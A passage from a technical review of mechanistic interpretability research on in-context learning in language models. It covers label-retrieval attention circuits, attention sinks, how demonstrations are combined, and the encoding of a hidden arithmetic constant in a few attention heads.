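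In Llama, which has 28 layers, the effect is largest in the middle layers, which fits the account. Patching the label tokens' keys and values moved the margin by 0.15 nats in layers 7–13 and again in layers 14–20, compared with 0.02 in the earliest layers and 0.04 in the latest. The class has not yet been written in the early layers, and it has already been read by the last ones. The full effect on these prompts was only 0.23 nats, so the Llama result is much weaker than the one in Qwen.

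Gao and Gao also inserted the class by hand, in prompts with the parity rule that the models had failed to learn. Adding u at both the matching labels and the query raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it at only one of these places did almost nothing. The rest of the circuit can evidently match a class that comes from outside, but the models still had not learned parity, since the experimenters supplied the class for both the demonstrations and the query.

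### How the query finds its labels

The readers also need the query's class. Replacing the query with one from the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats in Qwen. Two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, carried 40% of this effect, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carried almost none.

At the final arrow, these heads write a direction nearly unrelated to u, so a query in "-om" does not look like the stored class "-om". The cosine between the two directions is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. A reader can still match the two positions because it applies W_Q to one and W_K to the other before comparing them, and these matrices can turn two quite different codes into similar vectors. About 64% of what the two heads write falls within the directions that the readers use for matching, compared with 4% for random directions. In the other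 two models, more heads share this work.

Once a reader has its scores, the softmax determines how much attention the matching labels get. Part of it usually goes to an *attention sink*, a position (here the first token) that takes up attention a head does not use elsewhere. Suppose the prompt has N labels, n of them with the query's class. Let L be the score of a matching label and S the score of the sink, both measured relative to a non-matching label, which scores 0. If all remaining tokens together contribute r, the share of attention on matching labels is

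m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S).

In the twelve-demonstration prompt, n = 6 and N = 12. Take L = 2, S = 3 and r = 2 as round numbers for illustration. The matching labels contribute 6 × 7.39 = 44.3, the other labels 6, the remaining tokens 2 and the sink 20.1. The total is 72.4, so the six "quil" positions receive 61% of the attention. Two variations are useful later:

| Case | Matching labels | Other labels | Sink | Remaining tokens |
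|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 demonstrations, S = 3 | 61% | 8% | 28% | 3% |
| 12 demonstrations, S = 6 | 10% | 1% | 89% | under 1% |
| 18 demonstrations, S = 3 | 68% | 9% | 21% | 2% |

The formula follows directly from the softmax, but whether L, S and r stay fixed for a given head when the prompt changes is an empirical question. Only L and the sum r + e^S can be fitted, because r and S affect m only through that sum. Gao and Gao fitted these two quantities on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes, which have six, four, three or two matching labels respectively. The formula came within 10 percentage points of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama.

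The same constants also predicted attention in prompts with only one demonstration per class, which were not used in the fit. The median error was 7 percentage points in Qwen and 4 in Llama. These errors are small for a sharp reader that puts 60–80% of its attention on matching labels. But many heads put only a few per cent there, so an error of 7 points is larger than the value being predicted. The accuracy is also a little surprising, because these prompts have no repeated labels, which should change the sink's score.

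With eighteen demonstrations, the prediction failed. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 7 points on the median error, but it was 15 in Qwen and 13 in Llama. The formula nearly always predicted too much attention on the matching labels. The table's last row shows the problem. By the formula, adding matching labels should raise their combined share and take attention from the sink. But the sharpest readers in Qwen kept 34–36% on the sink at both prompt lengths, and one of the other heads put 18% on six matching labels and 19% on nine. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for the matching labels, which is split among more of them as they are added. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why.

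### The signal that switches the lookup on

A model that copied a label after every arrow would often make mistakes in ordinary text. Qwen's behaviour suggests that its copying depends on evidence in the prompt that copying is appropriate. It retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It could also retrieve a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt were repeated.

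To find the sign, Gao and Gao used twin prompts with four demonstrations each. One twin has two labels that each appear twice, and the other has four different labels. A single direction g at the final arrow separates them, with a value of about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Sixteen attention heads in layers 1–9 contribute to it by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Removing these heads lowered the +18 to about zero, about half of the way to −21, and the source of the remaining difference is unknown.

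When Gao and Gao added g to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score in three of the readers fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. The gap between matching and non-matching labels widened by less than half a nat. The signal therefore affects whether the readers attend to labels at all more than which labels they attend to. In the worked example, lowering S from 6 to 3 raises the matching labels' share from 10% to 61%.

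Attention to the sink can carry information, although Gao and Gao call it a "null action". *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of sinks in vision models. A head can attend to a sink whose value is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream, or it can use a sink with a substantial value to send the same information to many positions. The two uses look the same on an attention map. In Qwen, replacing the value at the first position with one from another prompt made the prediction 1.50 nats worse, so attention to that position does retrieve something.

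*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) independently supports the idea that sinks help heads switch off. In its experiments, sinks disappeared when each head had an explicit gate that depended on the current input, but not when the gate's setting was fixed.

The route from repeated labels to the answer is the least settled part of the circuit. In Qwen, removing g from the queries of twenty readers removed only a quarter to a third of g's effect on the margin, so most of the effect reaches the answer by routes that Gao and Gao have not identified. When they removed the heads that detect repeats, the margin on prompts with repeated labels fell by 0.28 nats in Qwen. On a mix of prompts with and without repeats, it fell by 0.39 nats in Llama but rose by 0.90 in SmolLM3. They regard the effect of these heads on behaviour as established only in Qwen. Llama's gate is also looser, as Llama answered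 with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, and the results suggest why a gate might develop. When the demonstrations always predicted the answer, the model learned the lookup but no gate. They then changed the training data so that the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Training on ordinary text might produce a gate for the same reason, since most of that text contains no demonstrations to look up, but this experiment can't show that it did.

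### Readers, brakes and the order of the demonstrations

Qwen has about ninety readers. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. Removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao think there are so many readers because each head's output is weak. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

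This is only part of the explanation. If the readers were interchangeable and merely weak, amplifying a few of them should make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This recovered about half of the loss with rare-word labels and much less with "foo" and "bar", and multiplying by eight made matters worse. The removed heads must have carried information that the other three lacked.

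Later components produce most of the answer from what the readers collect. Heads in layers 30–35 turn part of this information into logits, the late MLPs use another part, and some goes straight to the output. In Llama, the readers' contribution reaches the logits directly.

Liu's results are consistent with labels entering the computation in the later layers. When every demonstration in the prompt had the label "cat", the intermediate layers of a one-billion-weight Llama model still pointed to the correct animal in nearly all cases, including descriptions of dogs. The upper layers then replaced the answer with "cat". This is expected under Gao and Gao's account, because every label position in such a prompt holds the same value, so the model can retrieve no other label.

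Readers also favour recent demonstrations. Their scores rise by 0.5–0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, which gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an equally good match at the start. Qwen's 24 brakes, in layers 22–34, offset this preference by writing against the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then tends to prefer whichever label came last.

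Even with the brakes in place, reordering the demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts, although the average margin did not change. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a related weakness in tasks with invented vocabulary ("blimontar glemorax" for "red hat") and with a hidden arithmetic operator. One wrong demonstration among mostly correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and the size of the loss depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared. Gao and Gao suggest that the brakes help determine which label the model chooses in such conflicts, but they did not test the brakes on these tasks.

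### Whether the named heads are enough

To test whether the named heads left out much of the mechanism, Gao and Gao kept only those heads and the late MLPs at the final arrow, and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a comparable prompt. With 79 heads kept, Qwen's margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for "foo" and "bar", and from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare words. Keeping random sets of similar size left almost no margin.

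They later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. The resulting 189 heads, out of 1,152 in the model, gave a *larger* margin than the whole model, by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, so the heads left out apparently reduce the margin on balance. The set is therefore sufficient to retrieve the label, but it isn't a faithful small copy of the model, which would give the same margin. The test also leaves every earlier position untouched, so it checks how the model reads the labels when the writers have already stored the information there.

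The result depends heavily on the replacement values. When these were averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. Gao and Gao report that their first version of the test used badly matched prompts. Correcting this error changed one value from +0.49 to −0.28 relative to the whole model.

### An earlier circuit from ordinary text classification

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) had already described the general outline, a three-step circuit in larger models from the Llama 3 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The experiments used six ordinary datasets, such as film reviews and news topics, mostly with four demonstrations and natural labels like "positive" or "sports". First, the model summarises each input at the token just before the label, often a colon. It then merges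 the summary into the label token. At the query, attention heads find labels whose stored summaries resemble the new input and copy those labels.

Much of the evidence comes from measuring what each position contains. Cho and colleagues compared the residual stream with sentence embeddings from a separate model by checking whether both gave a text the same nearest neighbours. The match was best at the token before the label. A simple classifier trained on that token could still recover the input's class from the label token that followed, even when the label was wrong. The heads that carry the information forward did so about equally for right and wrong labels. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that the class signal does not depend on which label it accompanies.

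Cho and colleagues also cut connections between positions and measured the loss in accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.55% with four demonstrations, cutting a connection in all layers had these effects:

| Connection cut | Loss (points) | Loss from random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration's text → token before its label | 30.60 | 1.61 |
| Query's text → token before the answer | 28.38 | 0.55 |
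| Token before a label → that label | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| Labels → token before the answer | 10.22 | 0.06 |

Cutting each connection lowered accuracy more than cutting random ones, but the cut aimed at pairing lowered it by only 3.4 points. One reason may be that the labels were natural, so the model could often answer from pretraining knowledge; it scored 50.65% with no demonstrations. The cut also left open a direct route from the input's words to the label, the route that Gao and Gao's writers use. Accuracy stayed above the score without demonstrations even when the labels were cut off from the query, so information must have reached the answer in other ways. Cho and colleagues suggest several, including direct links between the tokens that come before each label.

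Their results show that label tokens contain both the label and the class of the input, and that the connections around them affect accuracy. Changing one fact at a time with twin prompts shows more precisely that the class acts through the keys and the label's identity through the values. Gao and Gao also identify the repeat signal and the brakes, neither of which appears in the earlier circuit, but they study a much narrower set of tasks and smaller models.

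*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, makes a similar criticism of ablation, which measures how much a head matters but not what it does. The paper sorts heads by their effect on the label logits. Some heads raise the logits of all the labels in use, and others raise the correct label's logit above those of its rivals. Heads with high induction scores mostly raised all the labels. In Gao and Gao's Llama experiments, such heads even kept some of the readers' attention on the sink. A standard induction score is therefore a poor way to find the heads that choose between "quil" and "zorp".

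*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) draws a coarser distinction, between the kind of answer a prompt requires and the specific pairing. Patching late MLP activations from a prompt about foods into one about sports shifted the output towards foods in every trial. Moving one pairing (Tim with basketball) into a prompt that paired Tim with tennis worked in only 62% of cases, and less often when pretraining knowledge interfered.

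### Scope and failed predictions

Gao and Gao limit their account to prompts with two classes, short inputs, mostly single-token labels and up to twelve demonstrations. They fully analysed only base models with three to four billion weights, although they also found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They did not study instructions, long answers or the pairing of many classes at once.

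Several predictions failed besides the one about eighteen demonstrations. Removing the seven heads that write most directly to the output should have lowered a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5, but it lowered the margin by 0.16, with an interval that included zero. Gao and Gao expected to find at most ten additional relevant heads in the last layers when they switched to ordinary words as labels, and found 37. They also expected the brakes to grow steadily stronger with model size, but the total effect was smaller at 8 billion weights than at 4 billion.

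The origin of the brakes is still unclear. If they exist to correct a preference for recent labels, training on prompts with many demonstrations should strengthen them, because the preference does more harm there. Gao and Gao briefly trained Qwen on such prompts and, for comparison, on prompts with few demonstrations. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the model trained on many demonstrations and by 1.44 in the one trained on few, about the same as before training, but the model's dependence on its readers roughly tripled in both cases.

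## Aggregation: how separate demonstrations are combined

Once each label position holds information about its own input, the model still has to combine the demonstrations into one answer. It might process each demonstration in isolation and pool the results at the last position, or it might first use earlier demonstrations to interpret later ones. The difference could matter for a demonstration such as "put → put" in a prompt about past tenses. It looks like an instruction to copy the word when read in isolation, but like an irregular verb when it follows "make → made".

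Bakalova and colleagues compared these two hypotheses in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. They cut every connection between positions except a chosen set and measured how much accuracy remained.

### Cutting the connections

An edge from position A to position B means attention heads at B can read from A. Pairing edges run from each input to its output (x_i → y_i), and pooling edges run from the outputs to the last position (y_i → t). Other edges connect earlier demonstrations to later ones, such as x_i → x_j or y_i → y_j, where j comes after i.

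To cut an edge from A to B, the team ran the model on a second prompt with random words in place of the inputs and outputs. In every layer and head, they then replaced the keys and values B received from A with A's keys and values from the second prompt. Other positions still received A's original keys and values. The random words had the same number of tokens and the same separators, so B still had information about the prompt's format but received none from A about the task.

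The *parallel circuit* keeps only the edges for pairing and pooling, plus the edge from the query to the last position. If the model processed each demonstration in isolation, this circuit should be enough. These are the accuracies for the model with 2 billion weights and ten demonstrations:

| Task | Example | Whole model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | pseudoscarus → pseudoscarus | 100% | 96% | 96% |
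| Present-Past | give → gave | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person-Sport | Kasey Keller → soccer | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalization | mousse → Mousse | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country-Capital | Malaysia → Kuala Lumpur | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the whole model's accuracy on the first three tasks, but less than 60% on Capitalization and Country-Capital. The chosen circuits, which add edges between demonstrations for every task except Copying, kept at least 90% on all five tasks.

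The Capitalization and Country-Capital tasks needed different connections between examples. Connecting each output to all later outputs raised accuracy on Capitalization from 55% to 97%, while connecting the inputs did not help. On Country-Capital, connecting the inputs raised accuracy from 41% to 81%, while connecting the outputs raised it only to 61%.

The figure of 90% slightly overstates how well the circuits do, because the team chose them by their accuracy with three and ten demonstrations. With five demonstrations, the Country-Capital circuit kept 78% of the whole model's accuracy and the Present-Past circuit kept 81%. The larger models are a fairer test because the team didn't use them to choose the circuits. In those models, the same circuits again kept at least 90% with ten demonstrations.

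Dependence on edges between demonstrations varied with the task as well as model size. On Country-Capital, the parallel circuit kept 87% of full accuracy in the 9-billion-parameter model and 90% in the 27-billion-parameter model. On Capitalization, it kept 16% and 34%, respectively.

### What the connections carry

To find out what information an edge carries, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the words behind it with others that preserved only some of the facts. For the edges from outputs to the last position in Country-Capital, substituting other correct pairs, such as "Panama → Panama City", did not reduce accuracy, so the model does not need the particular words from these edges. Mismatched pairs such as "France → London" sharply reduced accuracy, even though each still contained a country and a capital. The edges must therefore carry the relation between input and output.

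This held in four of the five tasks. The exception was Person-Sport, where the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when the edges carried sportspeople paired with the wrong sports. The model can apparently identify that task just from knowing that the prompt pairs people with sports. The same shortcut may explain some of the cases where Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm.

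The edges between demonstrations mostly carry information coarser than the relation itself, such as whether the words are countries or cities. In Country-Capital, replacing the earlier countries with unrelated words lowered accuracy, but replacing them with other countries did not. The same was true of replacing the outputs with unrelated words or other cities. Without this information, the model more often copied a word from the prompt. In Capitalization, the edges between outputs also carried some information about the relation, at least with three demonstrations.

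The team also tested how the last position distributes its attention by replacing that position's query vectors, or the keys at the outputs, with those from another valid prompt for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model was not searching for the demonstration most similar to the query. Such a search was unnecessary because every demonstration in these prompts illustrates the same relation. In Gao and Gao's nonce-label prompts, by contrast, the key-value lookup must select the right demonstrations, because some lead to "zorp" and others to "quil".

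### Task features in a sparse autoencoder

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked at the content of the activations more closely. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. In Gemma-1 2B, an older model, the team found two kinds that matter for demonstrations:

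- *Task-detection features* are active where the text has just completed a task. In prompts with demonstrations, 97% of their activity was on the outputs.
- *Task-execution features* are active just before the model has to do the task, and 90% of their activity was on the arrows. In ordinary text, the one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold".

Removing the detection features reduced the activity of the matching execution features in most tasks, even when the attention weights were held fixed. This is consistent with the edges from outputs to the last position in Gemma-2 and gives a more concrete idea of what passes along them.

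However, the study cannot show whether information passes between demonstrations. Kharlapenko and colleagues merged all outputs into one node of their graph, all arrows into another, and so on, so a connection between the first and third outputs does not appear as a connection between demonstrations. They also searched only the upper layers, from layer 10 of 18, whereas the edges between demonstrations in Gemma-2 act mainly in the lower half of the network. Their 500-node circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average, so other routes may contribute.

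Both studies used familiar material. Gemma learned the capital of Malaysia in training, so the demonstrations only have to show that the answer should be a capital. Learning that the inputs are countries already narrows down the task considerably. A model might combine demonstrations differently for a relation it did not learn in training.

### A synthetic task with nothing to recall

Bakalova and colleagues removed pretraining knowledge altogether in a separate experiment on linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden vector v of 20 numbers, and each demonstration pairs a vector x with the number y = v·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The model must give y for a new x. Since v changes from prompt to prompt, the model can infer it only from the demonstrations.

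The team trained small transformers on this task from scratch, with some connections missing throughout training, so the networks could adapt to their absence. This answers an objection to the Gemma experiments. Gemma was trained with all its connections, so a loss of accuracy after cutting some of them shows that Gemma uses them, but a model trained without them might have learned to do the task another way.

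A small example shows why isolated processing can fall short. One pooling step can carry out one step of gradient descent, a standard method for improving an estimate gradually. Starting from zero, it estimates v from N demonstrations as

v̂ = η (y_1x_1 + y_2x_2 + … + y_Nx_N),

where η is a fixed step size. Suppose that v is (3, 1) and the prompt has three demonstrations:

```
(1, 0) -> 3
(1, 0) -> 3
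(0, 1) -> 1
```

The sum is (6, 1), and no value of η scales it to (3, 1), because the first direction occurs twice and is therefore counted twice. To correct this, the network must account for how the inputs overlap, which no single demonstration shows. Edges between demonstrations let the network compare them before pooling. A deep network can also correct the estimate at the last position by pooling again in later layers.

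The results fit this reasoning. Bakalova and colleagues trained networks with 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers on prompts with 10 to 40 demonstrations. The parallel circuit had a much lower error than random guessing, but in shallow networks it was far worse than the full transformer. Adding edges between inputs narrowed the gap, and adding edges between outputs closed all or nearly all of it. With both kinds of edges, the circuit matched the full transformer.

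Edges between demonstrations can therefore help when there is nothing to recall. But these networks were trained only on regression, so the experiment cannot show that a language model uses such edges for the same purpose with invented words or rules.

### Ambiguous demonstrations

A controlled task can also hide the step between demonstrations. In the main experiment, the parallel circuit scored 93% on Present-Past and the whole model scored 99%, so the task seemed hardly to need that step. Bakalova and colleagues then replaced some of the ten demonstrations with verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose present and past forms are the same, so that these demonstrations fit both Present-Past and Copying.

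| Ambiguous demonstrations | Whole model | Parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 99% | 93% |
| 3 of 10 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 of 10 | 98% | 80% |
| 7 of 10 | 95% | 56% |

The three remaining clear verbs were enough for the whole model, but the parallel circuit often copied the query. Adding edges between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised the circuit's accuracy only to 68%. A larger set of edges, several of which passed through the separators inside the prompt, raised it to 90%.

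These edges could help in at least two ways. The ambiguous demonstrations might take in information from the clear ones, so that the position after "put" comes to represent the past tense. Or the clear demonstrations might change when their neighbours are ambiguous, so that they outweigh those neighbours.

To separate these, the team patched the keys and values that the last position reads from the outputs. Before any patch, accuracy was 90%:

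| Outputs patched | Source of the new keys and values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ones | A prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 90% |
| Ambiguous ones | A prompt with only clear verbs | 94% |
| Clear ones | A prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 2% |
| Clear ones | A prompt with only clear verbs | 46% |

The first row is evidence against the idea that the model reinterprets "put". Even if the ambiguous outputs take in information from the clear ones, the answer does not depend on it. The last row is more surprising, because accuracy fell by almost half even though the patched-in activations came from good past-tense demonstrations. A clear demonstration evidently gets something useful from its ambiguous neighbours that it lacks when all the verbs are clear.

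### Pooling as a weighted sum

A follow-up by the same group suggests what it acquires. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed the function vector f of a whole prompt in six models. They also computed a vector f_i for each demonstration, by letting the last position read only that demonstration and the query. The whole is roughly a weighted sum of the parts:

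f ≈ w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + … + w_nf_n

The weights depend on the order of the demonstrations but are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the true vector was at least 0.925. Adding the sum to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the true vector's effect on accuracy.

The cosine overstates how well the sum captures an individual prompt. Demonstrations of the same task produce similar vectors, so the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 when the team used demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts. The effect on accuracy is better evidence that the sum preserves what the model uses.

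Edges between demonstrations change how much weight each demonstration gets. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of which had clear verbs, those three received 61% of the attention paid to demonstrations. When the team cut the edges, their share fell to 32%, close to the 30% they would get if all ten were weighted equally. In prompts with five demonstrations, where the second and fourth were clear, those two had the largest fitted weights. In order, the five weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01.

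Wang and colleagues then restored the effect of these edges separately for the queries and keys, which direct attention, and for the values, which supply content. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt layout, restoring the effect on queries and keys improved accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146, compared with 56 for values. The useful change in a clear demonstration is therefore probably in its key, which draws more attention to the demonstration. On ordinary tasks, neither restoration improved accuracy by five points in 48 of 90 combinations, so this step often adds little when the prompt is unambiguous.

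### Two rules for the same number lists

With verbs, the clear demonstrations settle which rule applies. A prompt can also leave the rule open altogether, as in this example, adapted from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*:

```
[2, 5] -> 2
[4, 3] -> 4
[1, 6] ->
```

The rule could be "choose the even number" or "choose the first number":

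| Line | Even number | First number |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 5] → 2 | fits | fits |
| [4, 3] → 4 | fits | fits |
| [1, 6] → | 6 | 1 |

The two rules must give different answers to the query. For the paper's example, [6, 1], both give 6, so the answer doesn't show which rule the model followed.

In the control prompts, the second demonstration was [3, 4] → 4, which rules out "the first number". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then chose the even number 94% of the time, compared with 0% when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure caused by ambiguity, but choosing the first number fits the ambiguous demonstrations equally well. The 0% score shows which rule the model prefers, but it is a poor measure of the model's ability to combine evidence.

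No edge between these demonstrations can supply the missing information, but a third demonstration, [3, 8] → 8, would. The prompt would then resemble the one with verbs. Pooling could still give the wrong answer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each of the two ambiguous demonstrations, processed in isolation, adds 0.8 to "first" and 0.2 to "even", while the clear one adds 1 to "even". The totals are 1.6 for "first" and 1.4 for "even", so the model answers 1, although only "even" fits all three demonstrations. If the model doubles the weight of the clear demonstration, the total for "even" rises to 2.4 and the model answers 6.

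Yang and colleagues also looked for the competing rules inside the model. They converted the outputs of attention heads into words and searched for heads whose words describe the task. For "the first number", these words included "first" and "beginning". The ambiguous prompts activated more of the heads for "first" and fewer of the heads for "even" than the control prompts. The heads for "even" are less convincing, because their words were mostly "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe any list of two numbers. The experiment did not cut edges between demonstrations either, so the competition could arise before or after pooling.

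Demonstrations can also contradict each other outright. In one of the prompts that Jiao and colleagues used, "?" stands for a hidden operation:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three demonstrations use addition and one uses subtraction. When a single wrong demonstration made a correct answer incorrect, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed that demonstration's operation 81% of the time. Simple classifiers could detect both operations in the middle layers. If the model combines demonstrations as a weighted sum, giving the wrong one too much weight would produce this pattern. But the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the error could also have arisen in that reasoning. Removing up to ten of the attention heads most affected by the wrong demonstration improved accuracy by as much as 11% in relative terms in one Llama model, but by no more than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

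## Aggregation in arithmetic: a hidden constant and off-by-one addition

In a prompt about capital cities, it is hard to specify exactly what one demonstration contributes to the answer. This is easier when each answer is the input plus a hidden constant k. The demonstration "12 -> 17" contributes a 5, and an experimenter can look for that 5 in the model's activations and follow it to the final arrow. The query alone does not reveal k, so any information about k at that arrow must come from the demonstrations.

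Hu and colleagues did this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 87% of queries correctly after five demonstrations. Llama 3 treats every number below 1,000 as a single token, so guessing only the first digit does not count as a correct answer.

### Finding the heads that carry k

The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. For each head h and constant k, Hu and colleagues computed a_h(k), the head's average output at the final arrow over 100 prompts. They then looked for a small set of heads whose averages could replace the demonstrations.

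Each head has a coefficient c_h between 0 and 1, and the function vector for k is the weighted sum

v_k = c_1a_1(k) + c_2a_2(k) + … + c_1024a_1024(k).

The team added v_k to the residual stream at the arrow of a bare query, such as "47 ->", about a third of the way through the network. They then adjusted the coefficients to make this objective as small as possible:

average over k and x of [−log P(x + k)] + λ(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_1024)

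The first part is small when the model gives the correct sum a high probability. The second part is a penalty, with λ = 0.05, that pushes a head's coefficient to zero unless the head improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty.

The search kept 33 heads, all with coefficients above 0.2. The other 991 coefficients were below 0.01. The coefficients also worked for the five of the thirty values of k that the team had left out of the search, with 87% accuracy compared with 92% for prompts with demonstrations.

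Many of the 33 heads might carry only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. To check, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average for one k with its average over all k, which keeps the general information but removes k. They did this for more and more of the 33 heads:

| Where the information about k comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five demonstrations, no intervention | 87% |
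| All 33 heads | 85% |
| The 11 of these heads in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Three heads in those layers | 79% |
| The best two | 61% |
| The best one | 21% |
| The best one, multiplied by six | 85% |

The method that Todd and colleagues used to find function-vector heads did much worse here. Its top 33 heads gave an accuracy of 31%, and its top ten gave 5%. Only 13 heads were on both lists. The method scores one head at a time, which may be why it did worse. In the table, even the best head has a small effect at its normal strength, although its output contains nearly all the information about k that the model needs.

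The other two heads reached 83% and 66% when the team multiplied their outputs by five. No other head in the two layers got above 19% at any strength. The three heads therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of k. In the nonce-label prompts, by contrast, Gao and Gao could recover at most about half of the loss by amplifying three readers.

Adding a vector to a bare query shows that the vector contains k, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test whether it does, Hu and colleagues went back to prompts with five demonstrations and replaced the three heads' outputs with their general averages. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to random trios from the other 30 heads, accuracy stayed at 86% or more in 95% of trials. The three heads therefore matter far more than the rest. But guessing would give about 3%, so at 43% the model must still be getting k from somewhere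 else, perhaps backup heads.

### A six-dimensional code for k

A head's output in this model has 128 dimensions, but it varies with k along very few directions. The team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which each head's thirty averages differ most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six in each of the three heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

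Most coordinates in this six-dimensional space rise and fall in waves as k increases. Hu and colleagues rotated and stretched the space so that its six directions closely followed waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it can represent the units digit of k but not the tens digit. The four directions with periods 2, 5 and 10 together encode the units digit, and the two slower waves give the rough size of k. Between 17 and 18, for example, the slow waves hardly change, while the wave with period 2 flips from one extreme to the other.

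Some of this fit comes from the method's flexibility, since the team searched over many periods and phases and fitted six coefficients to thirty points. The interventions are better evidence. When the best head's vector kept only the four units directions, the model usually got the units digit right, even when the whole answer was wrong. Without those directions, it often got the units digit wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all of the wrong answers. The evidence was somewhat weaker for the third head.

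Removing the direction with period 2, which separates odd from even, did little harm. Hu and colleagues point out that a guess about parity is right half the time anyway. The code may also be redundant, because two waves with period 10 and different phases are enough to determine the units digit, and therefore parity.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already found similar waves in models doing ordinary addition. The heads may therefore output k in a form that the model's existing mechanism for addition can use directly. This would explain how a vector taken from other prompts can make the model add 17 to a number in a new prompt.

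Low-dimensional codes also appear outside arithmetic. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts about several kinds of factual relation. They corrupted the demonstrations, then restored only a subspace of 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions instead recovered none. They warn that patching a subspace can steer a model without showing which subspace the original computation used. The same caution applies to vectors added to a bare query.

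### From each output to the final arrow

The six-dimensional code also makes it possible to work backwards from the final arrow to the demonstrations. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions t:

output = Σ α_t W_O W_V z_t

Here z_t is the residual stream at position t and α_t is the attention that the final arrow pays to it. Let Π be the projection onto the head's six directions. Projection is linear, so it applies to each term separately:

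Π(output) = Σ α_t (Π W_O W_V z_t)

The term in brackets is what the head extracts from position t, and α_t is that term's weight in the total. Both were largest at the demonstrations' outputs, which agrees with the pooling edges that Bakalova and colleagues found in Gemma-2.

To see what the head extracts, Hu and colleagues used prompts in which every demonstration has its own k:

```
12 -> 17 # 40 -> 52 # 23 -> 26 # 61 -> 69 # 35 -> 54 # 47 ->
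```

The five constants here are 5, 12, 3, 8 and 19. In a random prompt of this kind, the team compared the vector extracted at each output with the head's typical vectors for all thirty values of k. The best match was always the vector for that demonstration's own constant. In the example above, "17" would match the vector for 5 and "52" the vector for 12. The subtraction y − x has therefore taken place at the output's position before the head at the final arrow reads it. This is literal pairing, since that position holds a quantity that depends on both the input and the output.

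Adding these vectors differs from averaging the constants. In an idealised code for the units digit, with one cosine and one sine of period 10, k = 3 is about (−0.31, 0.95) and k = 8 is about (0.31, −0.95). The two vectors cancel out and leave no information about the units digit, whereas the average of 3 and 8 is 5.5. Such a code works well when the demonstrations agree, because identical vectors reinforce one another, but the sum of conflicting vectors may not represent any sensible compromise.

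### Self-correction between demonstrations

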